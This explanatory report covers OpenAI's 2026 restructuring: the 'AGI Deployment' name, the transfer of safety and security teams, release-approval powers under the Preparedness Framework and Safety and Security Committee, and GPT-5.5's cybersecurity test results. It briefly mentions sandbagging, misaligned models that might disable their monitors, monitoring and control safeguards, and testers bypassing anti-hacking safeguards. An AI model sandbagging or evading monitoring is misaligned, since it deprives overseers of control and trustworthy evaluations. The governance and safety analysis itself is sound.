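| Revenue sharing | Continues until the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap; Microsoft stops paying OpenAI |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Runs through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Runs through 2032; not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | End when the panel verifies AGI, or after 2030 if that comes first | Not mentioned |
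| Sale of OpenAI's API on other companies' clouds | Microsoft's Azure has exclusivity until AGI | Allowed |

OpenAI therefore had a lot of money at stake in the word "AGI" when it renamed Simo's organisation, but the new name did not affect the contract. To trigger the clauses, OpenAI would have had to declare AGI and then convince the panel, and nobody reported that it tried. Under the April terms, its payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and The Verge came to the same conclusion.

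### Did the name mean that AGI had arrived?

The name "AGI Deployment" probably didn't mean that OpenAI was claiming to have built AGI. Altman had been careful about this before. In January 2025, when rumours spread that OpenAI had built AGI, he wrote, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." Fortune (2025) reported that he told fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold, though in the same month he wrote that he was confident the company knew how to build AGI. No report of the March memo includes an announcement that it had now done so. When Brockman said in September that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, he presented it as his personal view, which would have been odd if the company had already made the claim in March.

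Brockman had also described AGI more loosely. At OpenAI's 2025 developer conference, he called it a "continuous process" and "an important milestone, but not the end", according to Fortune (2025). If AGI arrives gradually, a company can deploy it gradually too, and an organisation called AGI Deployment can start work before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived. The phrase is an old one at OpenAI. In its charter, the company promises to use any influence it gains over "AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all.

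A supporter could therefore see the name as a statement of purpose. OpenAI exists to build AGI and make it useful, and Simo ran the half of the company responsible for making its work useful. Sottiaux's six-month forecast suggests that at least some people building the products sincerely expected very capable systems soon.

A sceptic might see the name as marketing, since OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and "AGI" sounds more valuable than "applications". Reuters placed the change of title in the run-up to the share offering, but didn't call it marketing. The name also didn't fit OpenAI's other messages. In April, Altman published new principles for the company that put less emphasis on AGI than the charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

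Marketing was probably part of the motive for the name, but the evidence is circumstantial. Simo was one of the company's main public voices, so her title was bound to reach investors and the press. But Altman introduced the name in an internal message that OpenAI never published, and investors had already promised most of the money in that month's funding round. OpenAI probably considered AGI close enough to name a division after, but the name did not commit the company to a date.

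### How the organisation came apart

Simo told staff on 3 April that she was taking "several weeks" of medical leave because her postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic nervous system disorder that affects heart rate and blood pressure, had worsened. She wrote that she had put off tests and treatments for her entire time at OpenAI to avoid missing a day of work. The day before, she had announced that OpenAI was buying the talk show TBPN, a surprising purchase for a company that was giving up side projects.

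Simo's responsibilities went to four people, according to Axios, so the single organisation that Altman had created for her in 2025 no longer operated as one. Brockman, who had just taken charge of the security team, also took over the product organisation. Friar, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and chief revenue officer Denise Dresser split business and operations. Lightcap handed most of his duties as chief operating officer to Dresser and moved to special projects, where he would report directly to Altman and work on a joint venture with private equity firms to sell OpenAI's software to businesses.

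In May Brockman officially took over product strategy. He merged ChatGPT, Codex and the API into one product organisation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*. Sottiaux would lead the central team and build the superapp. Nick Turley, who had run ChatGPT, moved to business products, and Ashley Alexander, who had run health products, took over consumer products. The Next Web called Brockman's appointment permanent. But OpenAI still expected Simo to return and said she had worked on the restructuring, according to The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams*.

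On 9 July Simo announced that her recovery would take much longer than she had expected and that she would become a part-time adviser instead of returning to the job. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, Spud's successor, and unveiled the superapp, sixteen weeks after confirming the plan for it. The app included a new agent meant to give office workers the power of coding tools at a lower price.

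Сизов wrote that Altman now had to find a successor to Simo. PYMNTS reported that, according to CNBC's sources, OpenAI had no plans to hire one and Brockman was the new second-in-command. Friar and Kwon took over the rest of Simo's duties. By August, Brockman was meeting more customers and teams than ever before, a person familiar with the situation told Axios. Lightcap and Dresser left that month. Another Axios source called the departures an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders.

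The name "AGI Deployment" has probably fallen out of use. Reuters still used it in Simo's title in July, but CNBC was already using her old title, chief executive of applications. Nobody inherited either title. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a replacement for the name, and coverage of Brockman's reorganisation refers only to the product organisation.

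## What did Altman's oversight of safety consist of, and who took it over?

Until 24 March 2026, OpenAI's safety and security teams reported directly to Altman. After the memo, they reported to Mark Chen and Greg Brockman, who both reported to him. Altman kept the final responsibility that any chief executive has, but with one more manager between him and the teams. There is little public evidence of how he oversaw the teams when they reported directly to him.

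### On and off the safety committee

In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, a research team it had set up a year earlier to find ways for people to control AI systems smarter than themselves. The company had promised the team 20% of its compute, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left, and the remaining members joined other research teams. Leike complained publicly that safety had lost out to "shiny products".

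Less than ten days later, OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee. Board chairman Bret Taylor chaired it, and Altman was one of three other directors on it (OpenAI, 2024). *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) overstates Altman's role by saying he would lead the committee. Five employees also had seats, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and advise the full board. Altman was helping to review a company he ran, and as a director he would also help decide what to do about the findings.

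Altman left the committee when the review ended. On 16 September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent body with the power to delay a release, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The announcement lists the new members but doesn't mention Altman's departure. In *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, Morris (2024) interpreted his removal as a response to concerns about conflicts of interest, which is the obvious explanation.

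Nine days later Altman took on more direct management responsibility. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, resigned along with two research leaders, and he told staff that six people would now report to him. Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup* reproduces his note. The six included Chen, the new head of research; Matt Knight, the head of security; and Joshua Achiam, whom Altman had just appointed to the new role of head of mission alignment. Altman wrote that he had spent most of the past year on non-technical matters and was looking forward to working on technology and products.

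Many of the people who worked on long-term risks were leaving OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a critic of the company, told Fortune (2024) that, by his own count, the number of staff focused on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. OpenAI also lost its AGI Readiness team in October, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned.

### What Altman wrote in May 2025

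Safety Systems, the main safety organisation, wasn't on Altman's September 2024 list. It was reporting to him by 7 May 2025, when he announced Fidji Simo's appointment. In a message OpenAI published at the time, he told staff that he would increase his "focus on Research, Compute, and Safety Systems", which would "continue to report directly to" him.

After the March 2026 memo, research still reported to Altman, but safety was now part of research. He reversed course but didn't break a promise, because the May message set no end date.

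In December 2025 Altman personally advertised on X for a head of preparedness, and in February he announced whom he had hired, so he doesn't seem to have lost interest in safety gradually. The simplest explanation for his withdrawal is the one he gave staff, that he needed the time for data centres and fundraising. The Information's summary of its own article, which Parekh quotes, also described the change as "narrowing CEO Altman's direct reports".

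### The teams in March 2026

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024, after Lilian Weng left to co-found Thinking Machines Lab. According to The Next Web, his responsibilities included model alignment, the rules used to reward models in training, and tests for dangerous capabilities.

The **Preparedness** team assesses whether a model could contribute to catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. Aleksander Mądry set it up in 2023. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved him to another research job the following year. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in spring 2025 to become what he called "an intern" on a healthcare team. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI had put all safety governance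 under its internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews whether safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI then seems to have had no head of preparedness until February 2026. The job paid $555,000 a year plus equity, and Altman warned applicants that it would be "stressful", according to *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025). He wanted someone to help decide how to release models with biological capabilities and how to gain confidence that self-improving systems were safe to run. He chose Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic and called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro wrote that there was a lot to do and "not much time to do it". He had been in the job for less than two months when Altman handed over oversight of safety.

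**Alignment research** is the study of how to make models reliably do what people intend. Mia Glaese was vice-president of research and head of alignment by July 2026, according to Wired's Maxwell Zeff. If she already held both titles in March, alignment research was probably part of Chen's organisation before the memo and didn't have to move.

**Security.** Knight was chief information security officer when he began reporting to Altman in 2024. Reports on the handover don't name the person running security in March 2026.

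OpenAI had closed a fifth team, Mission Alignment, by February. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees moved to other teams and that its leader, Achiam, became "chief futurist". *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'* (Panda, 2026) reported that Achiam still saw his job as helping to ensure that AGI benefits humanity.

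Mission Alignment did different work from Superalignment, although The Next Web calls it Superalignment's successor. TechCrunch, in a passage quoted on Ftrain, described a team that communicated OpenAI's mission to the public and to employees. Altman's original instructions to Achiam were similarly broad, asking him to work across the company to get the "pieces (and culture)" right. Neither description mentions testing models or building safeguards, so closing the team probably had little direct effect on the safety of Spud. But it left OpenAI without a team devoted to asking whether the company was keeping to its mission.

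### The new reporting lines

| Team | Leader in March 2026 | Reported to before the memo | Reported to after the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Systems | Johannes Heidecke | Altman | Chen, who reported to Altman |
| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | Probably Heidecke | Probably Heidecke |
| Alignment research | Probably Mia Glaese | Probably Chen | Chen |
| Security | Not reported | Altman | Brockman, who reported to Altman |

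Some entries are uncertain because The Information and Heath reported only that "safety" went to Chen and "security" to Brockman. The safety teams were almost certainly Safety Systems, which Altman had said he was directly responsible for. Preparedness probably moved with it, since Heidecke's work included the tests for dangerous capabilities.

A manager typically chooses a team's leader, sets its priorities and settles its disputes with other teams. Suppose Heidecke wanted another week to test a model and the researchers who had trained it wanted to move on. Before the memo, the two sides had no common manager below Altman, so he would have had to settle a serious disagreement. After the memo, Chen could settle it, and Altman might never hear about it. Heidecke could presumably still go to Altman, but he would be bypassing Chen, his manager.

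Chen was a natural choice because his job as chief research officer already included safety. OpenAI had also written in September 2024 that it had reorganised its research, safety and policy teams to work together more closely.

The choice of Brockman is harder to explain. The name of his "scaling" organisation suggests that it builds the systems for training and running large models. If so, security moved closer to the computers and model files it has to protect. But Brockman was an unusual manager. The Information noted in its chart of OpenAI's leadership, updated two days after the memo, that he "spends most of his time writing code". That note may have been written before the memo, and it was soon out of date, because ten days after taking over security he was also running OpenAI's products.

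### What Altman did as overseer

Altman's appointments are the best-documented part of his oversight. He created Achiam's role, advertised for a head of preparedness and announced the person he had hired. He also belonged to the safety committee during its 90-day review. The committee examined the safety tests of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Altman was probably still a member at the time, because o1 came out four days before the announcement of the committee's new membership. o1 is the release most clearly linked to a formal safety review in which he took part as a committee member.

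Much less is public about his day-to-day management of the safety teams. OpenAI hasn't published how often he met Heidecke or whether he read test results before a launch. Nobody has reported that he delayed a model at the safety teams' request, or that he overruled them while they reported to him, though he may have done both. Without such evidence, outsiders can't tell how much protection OpenAI lost when he stepped back.

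Some of Altman's critics would say that little was lost when he withdrew from safety oversight. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation in April 2026, reported that board members had tried to remove him over allegations that he had deceived them about safety protocols. The board dismissed him in November 2023, and he returned within days. The allegations are his opponents' account and concern the period before any of the roles described here. But anyone who believes them has little reason to think that safety was better managed when Altman oversaw it himself.

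### Zaremba and the OpenAI Foundation

Altman told only his staff about the handover, but he also wrote about safety in public that day. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, had announced its plans for the coming year. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, would join the foundation as Head of AI Resilience. He had led the company's early robotics work and later helped start its work on reasoning models, according to *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026).

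Zaremba runs a grant programme and didn't take over any of the teams that Altman gave up. The announcement doesn't give him any authority over OpenAI's models. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) wrote that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes, but he didn't say how much each would get. The resilience work would start with biosecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on children.

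Altman wrote on X that it was critical to change how the world thinks about safety "to include a resilience-style approach", and that no company could deal with the new threats from AI on its own, according to Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm* (2026). He was proposing an addition to work on the models themselves. In the public parts of the memo, he didn't connect the idea to the handover.

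### What a "resilience-style approach" means

A developer makes a model safer by changing the model or controlling access to it. Resilience is society's ability to withstand what AI does once people use it widely. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares the two approaches with the response to climate change, in which countries cut emissions and also prepare for the warming they fail to prevent. It also uses the example of road safety, where seat belts and airbags made crashes less deadly, but so did speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving.

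For example, OpenAI uses refusals, filters and limits on access to stop its models from helping someone make a biological weapon. A resilience programme, by contrast, would prepare for somebody getting help anyway, perhaps from another company's model, by making dangerous materials harder to buy, detecting outbreaks sooner, and paying for protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba proposes such measures and prioritises those that work against any pathogen.

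This approach can protect people from any developer's models, while OpenAI's safeguards protect them only from OpenAI's own. Better outbreak detection, for example, helps no matter whose model was involved, and also when the outbreak is natural. Resilience can also address harm from models that work as intended. Zaremba told Heath that even the safest models would not solve the problem of disappearing jobs.

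In his 1 June essay, Zaremba wrote that OpenAI's early team had believed a good outcome depended mainly on alignment, but that he and his colleagues now see alignment as "only one part of the puzzle". Cybersecurity had been added to the three areas announced in March. The Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, about as much as OpenAI earned in two days at its March rate.

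The essay compares AI to fire and electricity, which both killed many people before societies developed fire departments, insulated wires, building codes and independent testing laboratories. Zaremba told Heath more bluntly that "there is no way to align fire." The comparison is weakest on the point that most concerns OpenAI, because developers have a great deal of influence over how their models behave, and nobody trains fire. Zaremba himself warns in the essay that models could deceive people or pursue goals of their own, which fire can't do. He also concedes that societies took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades to become resilient to electricity, while AI is changing within years.

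Two months before the Foundation's announcement, David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, had raised a more basic objection in an essay on resilience in general. He argued that reducing the risk of extinction should come first, because all other resilience is meaningless if humanity dies out (Krueger, 2026). Society can learn from a city fire because most people survive it, but it might not get a second chance if an AI system escaped human control completely.

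The Foundation's programme partly answers this objection by also funding work on the models. Zaremba wants independent institutions to evaluate them, public systems to check that companies are using them safely, and more research on alignment. Outside evaluators could find problems that a developer's own staff miss or have reasons to play down. But the Foundation's wealth comes largely from its stake in OpenAI, so evaluators it funds will need firm guarantees that they can publish unfavourable findings about OpenAI's models.

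## Who can stop a release at OpenAI?

Sam Altman and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can each stop a release. Under OpenAI's published rules, the chief executive makes the final decision on a release, and those rules didn't change when Altman handed the safety teams to Mark Chen. Chen's staff test models and build safeguards, but managing them doesn't in itself give him the power to approve or block a launch. Governments also gained influence over releases in 2026, mostly after Spud was on sale.

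### Which dangers the rules cover

OpenAI's procedure for dangerous capabilities is its Preparedness Framework. The version in force in March 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025. It covers only "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles lesser harms under other policies.

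The framework has three "Tracked Categories" of capability, each with two thresholds. A High model makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a Critical model creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
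| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

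The framework bars OpenAI from releasing a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it. OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because the risks didn't meet these criteria. It also keeps a list of capabilities that need more research, including working for long periods without direction and "sandbagging" (doing worse on a test than in real use).

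The 2025 version also changed what OpenAI may release. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". This change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to a model's risk after safeguards, while the new thresholds apply to what the model can do without them. A more worrying change lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

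### From the first test to a recommendation

Before releasing a model that the framework covers, OpenAI runs automated tests in each tracked category. It decides in advance what score would suggest the model may have crossed a threshold. The testers use the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If the scores leave doubt, it can add slower checks, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model.

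Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which OpenAI describes as "a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders". The group uses judgement as well as scores to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, and it can ask for more evidence. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document on how the company meets its legal duties, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold only because it couldn't rule that out.

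A model that crosses a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report. In it, staff list the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each one, the evidence that the protection works and the risk that remains. They have to consider both malicious users and misaligned models, which do harm on their own. Refusals and bans help against malicious users, and OpenAI might restrict a misaligned model's internet access or have another AI system monitor it.

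The SAG then recommends release, asks for further tests of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes changes. Under the framework, any demands it makes should be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. That is reasonable for a company that releases a model every few weeks, but it puts some pressure on the group to find a way to recommend release.

### Who makes the final decision

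The decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership, i.e., the CEO or a person designated by them". An appendix to the framework makes this person responsible for "accepting any residual risks and making deployment go/no-go decisions". The SAG cannot "filibuster", so Altman could release a model against its advice or without waiting for it. He could also block a model that the group had approved.

The chief executive may therefore delegate the decision. The Preparedness Framework doesn't limit whom he can choose or require him to announce the choice. Nobody has reported that Altman designated Chen or anyone else in March, and the known parts of his memo concern only who manages the teams. The Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, two months after the memo, calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks. It still refers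 readers to the same appendix for how the company decides on releases.

So Altman almost certainly kept the formal power. The public record doesn't show whether he personally approved Spud. This matters because Chen already manages both the people who build the models and those who test them. If Altman had also designated him to decide on releases, one executive would control every step below the board. OpenAI could settle this by naming the person who approves each model.

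The SAG gives Altman safety advice outside the new reporting lines, since its recommendations go to whoever makes the final decision. But it isn't very independent of management, because the chief executive or his designee appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Sandhini Agarwal was leading the group in April 2025, but the chair is supposed to rotate, and the framework doesn't name the members. If they are safety leaders, some have probably worked under Chen since March.

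### The committee that can overrule Altman

The SSC is above Altman in OpenAI's structure, so the March changes to the management below him didn't affect its powers. OpenAI named four members when it made the committee independent in September 2024:

- Zico Kolter, the chair.
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.
- Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command.
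- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

Paul Christiano joined them two years later. While working at OpenAI, he had helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these numbers were subjective.

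OpenAI's leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. OpenAI (2025) wrote in a summary of its safety commitments that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. At first this was a power that OpenAI had given the committee and could presumably take away.

That changed in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation kept control of it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states and could have opposed the plan. Before agreeing not to, they obtained commitments from OpenAI, which appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney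 General (2025):

- The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit.
- It can require further safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
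- OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

These commitments are stronger than those in the Preparedness Framework, under which the committee can review decisions and demand information but only "the Board" can reverse a decision. The memorandum also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It doesn't make clear whether the committee must approve every release or can only step in when it objects. But the parties can take disputes to a San Francisco court, and neither can end the agreement alone.

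### Has the committee ever stopped a model?

The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release or required changes to one. Fortune (2025) asked Kolter shortly after the reorganisation whether it had ever done either, and he declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. He said it could "request delays", which is milder than the language in the agreements. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) doesn't mention the committee in its account of that decision.

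Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of the company was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values. The lack of a public veto is weak evidence for this, though, because executives who know that the committee can halt a model may fix a problem before the committee has to use its power. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee works well in private or approves everything.

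The overlap between the boards gives Weissman's criticism more weight. At the time of the reorganisation, the nonprofit and the company had the same directors, except that Kolter sat only on the nonprofit's board. The committee's other three members therefore had duties to the company whose releases they might have to stop. OpenAI promised to add a second nonprofit-only director within a year, and Christiano joined the nonprofit's board about seven weeks before that deadline.

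A Chinese article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), goes further than the documents by crediting the committee with the final decision on new models, including GPT-6 Astra. The committee's decision is final if it chooses to intervene, but the framework leaves ordinary decisions to the chief executive. The article also reports that Kolter had made no public comment on a series of security incidents involving AI agents that summer. Christiano wrote that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the committee has so far published very little that anyone could verify.

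People inside OpenAI still treated the SSC and the SAG as important in October 2026. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed both bodies as holding "oversight responsibility for safety" in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter they wrote after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety staff.

### What governments could do in 2026

**California.** Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) in September 2025. According to AESOP Academy (2026), it requires large developers to publish a yearly framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. TensorFeed notes that its obligations began on 1 January 2026, so they applied to Spud. The law covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. OpenAI's compliance document gives the law's threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Developers must also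 follow the framework they publish and report on each new frontier model, but they don't need the state's permission to release one. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million.

**The European Union.** Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At OpenAI's March revenue of $2 billion a month, 3% would be about $720 million. OpenAI's models in the EU are the legal responsibility of its Irish subsidiary, whose directors oversee the risks there.

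The EU rules also cover some dangers that OpenAI's framework leaves out. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, but a year later its EU compliance document listed harmful manipulation as one of four risks. OpenAI still considers its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release, which can't stop a launch.

**The United States.** A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing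 System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

That seems right for the largest companies. A developer can refuse a voluntary request, but would find it uncomfortable to do so after seeing the government take a competitor's models off the market. The government's requirements are also hard to know, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

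When OpenAI released Spud on 23 April, the American order didn't exist and the Commission couldn't yet use its enforcement powers. OpenAI's own procedure therefore mattered more for Spud than for the models that followed.

### Working through a High cybersecurity rating

GPT-5.6 Sol, the July successor to Spud, went through OpenAI's procedure and also prompted a request from the government. OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity. In tests, Sol could find vulnerabilities and build parts of attacks, but it couldn't attack well-defended targets from start to finish on its own, so OpenAI didn't rate it Critical.

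The High rating meant that OpenAI needed safeguards against misuse before it could release the model to customers. It also needed safeguards against misalignment before its own staff could use the model on a large scale, since a model that can hack might disable the systems meant to monitor it. Both uses required strong security controls to protect the model.

OpenAI trained Sol to refuse dangerous requests and added programs that monitor the model's internal activity and can interrupt an answer. It reserved the most sensitive hacking abilities for trusted defenders. To look for ways around these protections, it ran automated attacks for more than 700,000 chip-hours, the equivalent of one Nvidia A100 chip running for 80 years.

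The table shows the role of each person or body in releasing such a model, based on the reporting lines of March 2026 and the legal powers in force since August.

| Person or body | Role | Can they stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff, under Chen | Test the model, build safeguards and report the results | No, but they can raise concerns |
| Security staff, under Brockman | Protect the model from theft and intrusion | No, but the model must meet the High security standard |
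| Safety Advisory Group | Decides whether the model is High and assesses its safeguards | No, it can only recommend against release |
| Altman, or a person he designates | Makes the final decision | Yes, his approval is necessary |
| Safety and Security Committee | Receives a briefing and reviews the decision | Yes |
| Full board | Oversees the chief executive | Yes, it can reverse his decision |
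| State of California | Enforces the duty to publish and follow a framework | No |
| European Commission | Can evaluate the model | Yes, within the EU |
| US government | Can ask for early access | Not under the executive order, but export controls give it leverage |

The only approval OpenAI clearly needs for a release is from Altman or his designee. The committee may also have to approve, depending on what its "effective approval right" means in practice. Chen has no formal veto, but as head of research he can delay a model by deciding that it isn't ready.

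A Critical rating makes the procedure much harder to follow, because the framework doesn't specify which safeguards a Critical model needs. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra. Eleven days later Axios reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called significantly stronger protections. OpenAI therefore had to decide which safeguards were sufficient for its most dangerous model so far while it was revising the framework.

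### What Altman gave up and what he kept

In March Altman handed direct management of the safety and security teams to Chen and Brockman. They can affect a release long before the formal decision, for instance by deciding how much time to allow for testing.

Altman kept the final decision on releases and the right to delegate it. Unless he has delegated his role, he still appoints the SAG and is responsible for giving the framework's safety work enough resources. He still manages Chen and Brockman, so he can overrule them. The SSC can overrule Altman, as it could before March.

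He also has a large say in changes to the rules. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, but its recommendation goes through the same process as a release, which ends with a decision by the chief executive or his designee.

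## What did the safety tests of Spud find?

GPT-5.5 was better at hacking than GPT-5.4 and behaved slightly worse, but no tester found that it had reached Critical, the more severe of OpenAI's two capability thresholds. The most worrying result was that experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got past the safeguards against its use for hacking in six hours, and couldn't confirm that OpenAI's repairs held.

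OpenAI published these results in its system card on release day, 23 April 2026. GPT-5.5 was its first major release after Altman handed the safety teams to Mark Chen. OpenAI reused many tests from GPT-5.4's system card, so the two models are easy to compare. The results are less useful for judging the handover, because OpenAI had probably done much of the work on the model before March.

### Hacking

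OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in cybersecurity, the same rating as GPT-5.4. Three organisations ran the main tests. One was Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models. Its results here come from OpenAI's summary.

| Test | Run by | What the model had to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber range | OpenAI | Complete an attack in each of 15 simulated scenarios, with 16 attempts at each | 93.33% | 73.33% |
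| Expert tasks, five attempts | AISI | Solve difficult, self-contained hacking problems | 90.5% | 71.4% |
| Expert tasks, one attempt | AISI | Solve the same kind of problem on the first try | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Corporate network | AISI | Carry out a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours | 1 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Carry out long attacks that combine many skills | 7 of 11 challenges | 5 of 11 challenges |

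On the cyber range, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds in any of its 16 attempts, so the score measures whether it can succeed given repeated attempts, not how reliably it does. GPT-5.5 passed 14 scenarios, GPT-5.4 passed 11, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12. A difference of one scenario means very little, since the older model outscored GPT-5.4 by that much. GPT-5.5's three-scenario lead over GPT-5.4 is stronger evidence of improvement, especially as AISI and Irregular also found improvements.

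AISI's percentages have wide margins of error, 12.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 19.8 for GPT-5.4 on the five-attempt test. The percentages are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 would have solved 19 and GPT-5.4 would have solved 15. AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model it had tested on short hacking tasks, but the model's lead was within the margin of error.

The 32-step network matters more because the model has to plan a whole attack and recover from mistakes. No earlier OpenAI model that AISI had tested completed it. Later publications give higher numbers for GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 3 successes in 10 attempts, and OpenAI's July system card for GPT-5.6 reports 2 in 10. Different test settings or luck may explain the differences. A model with a 20% success rate would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 38% of the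 time, and three or more times about 32% of the time.

AISI concluded that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small company's network on its own if the company had weak security and the attacker was already inside. The simulated network had no active defences. GPT-5.5 failed on a second network, which imitated an industrial control system. On a third, which has antivirus software on every machine, it reached step 21 of 23 in one of ten attempts, according to OpenAI's July card, so basic defences didn't always stop it early.

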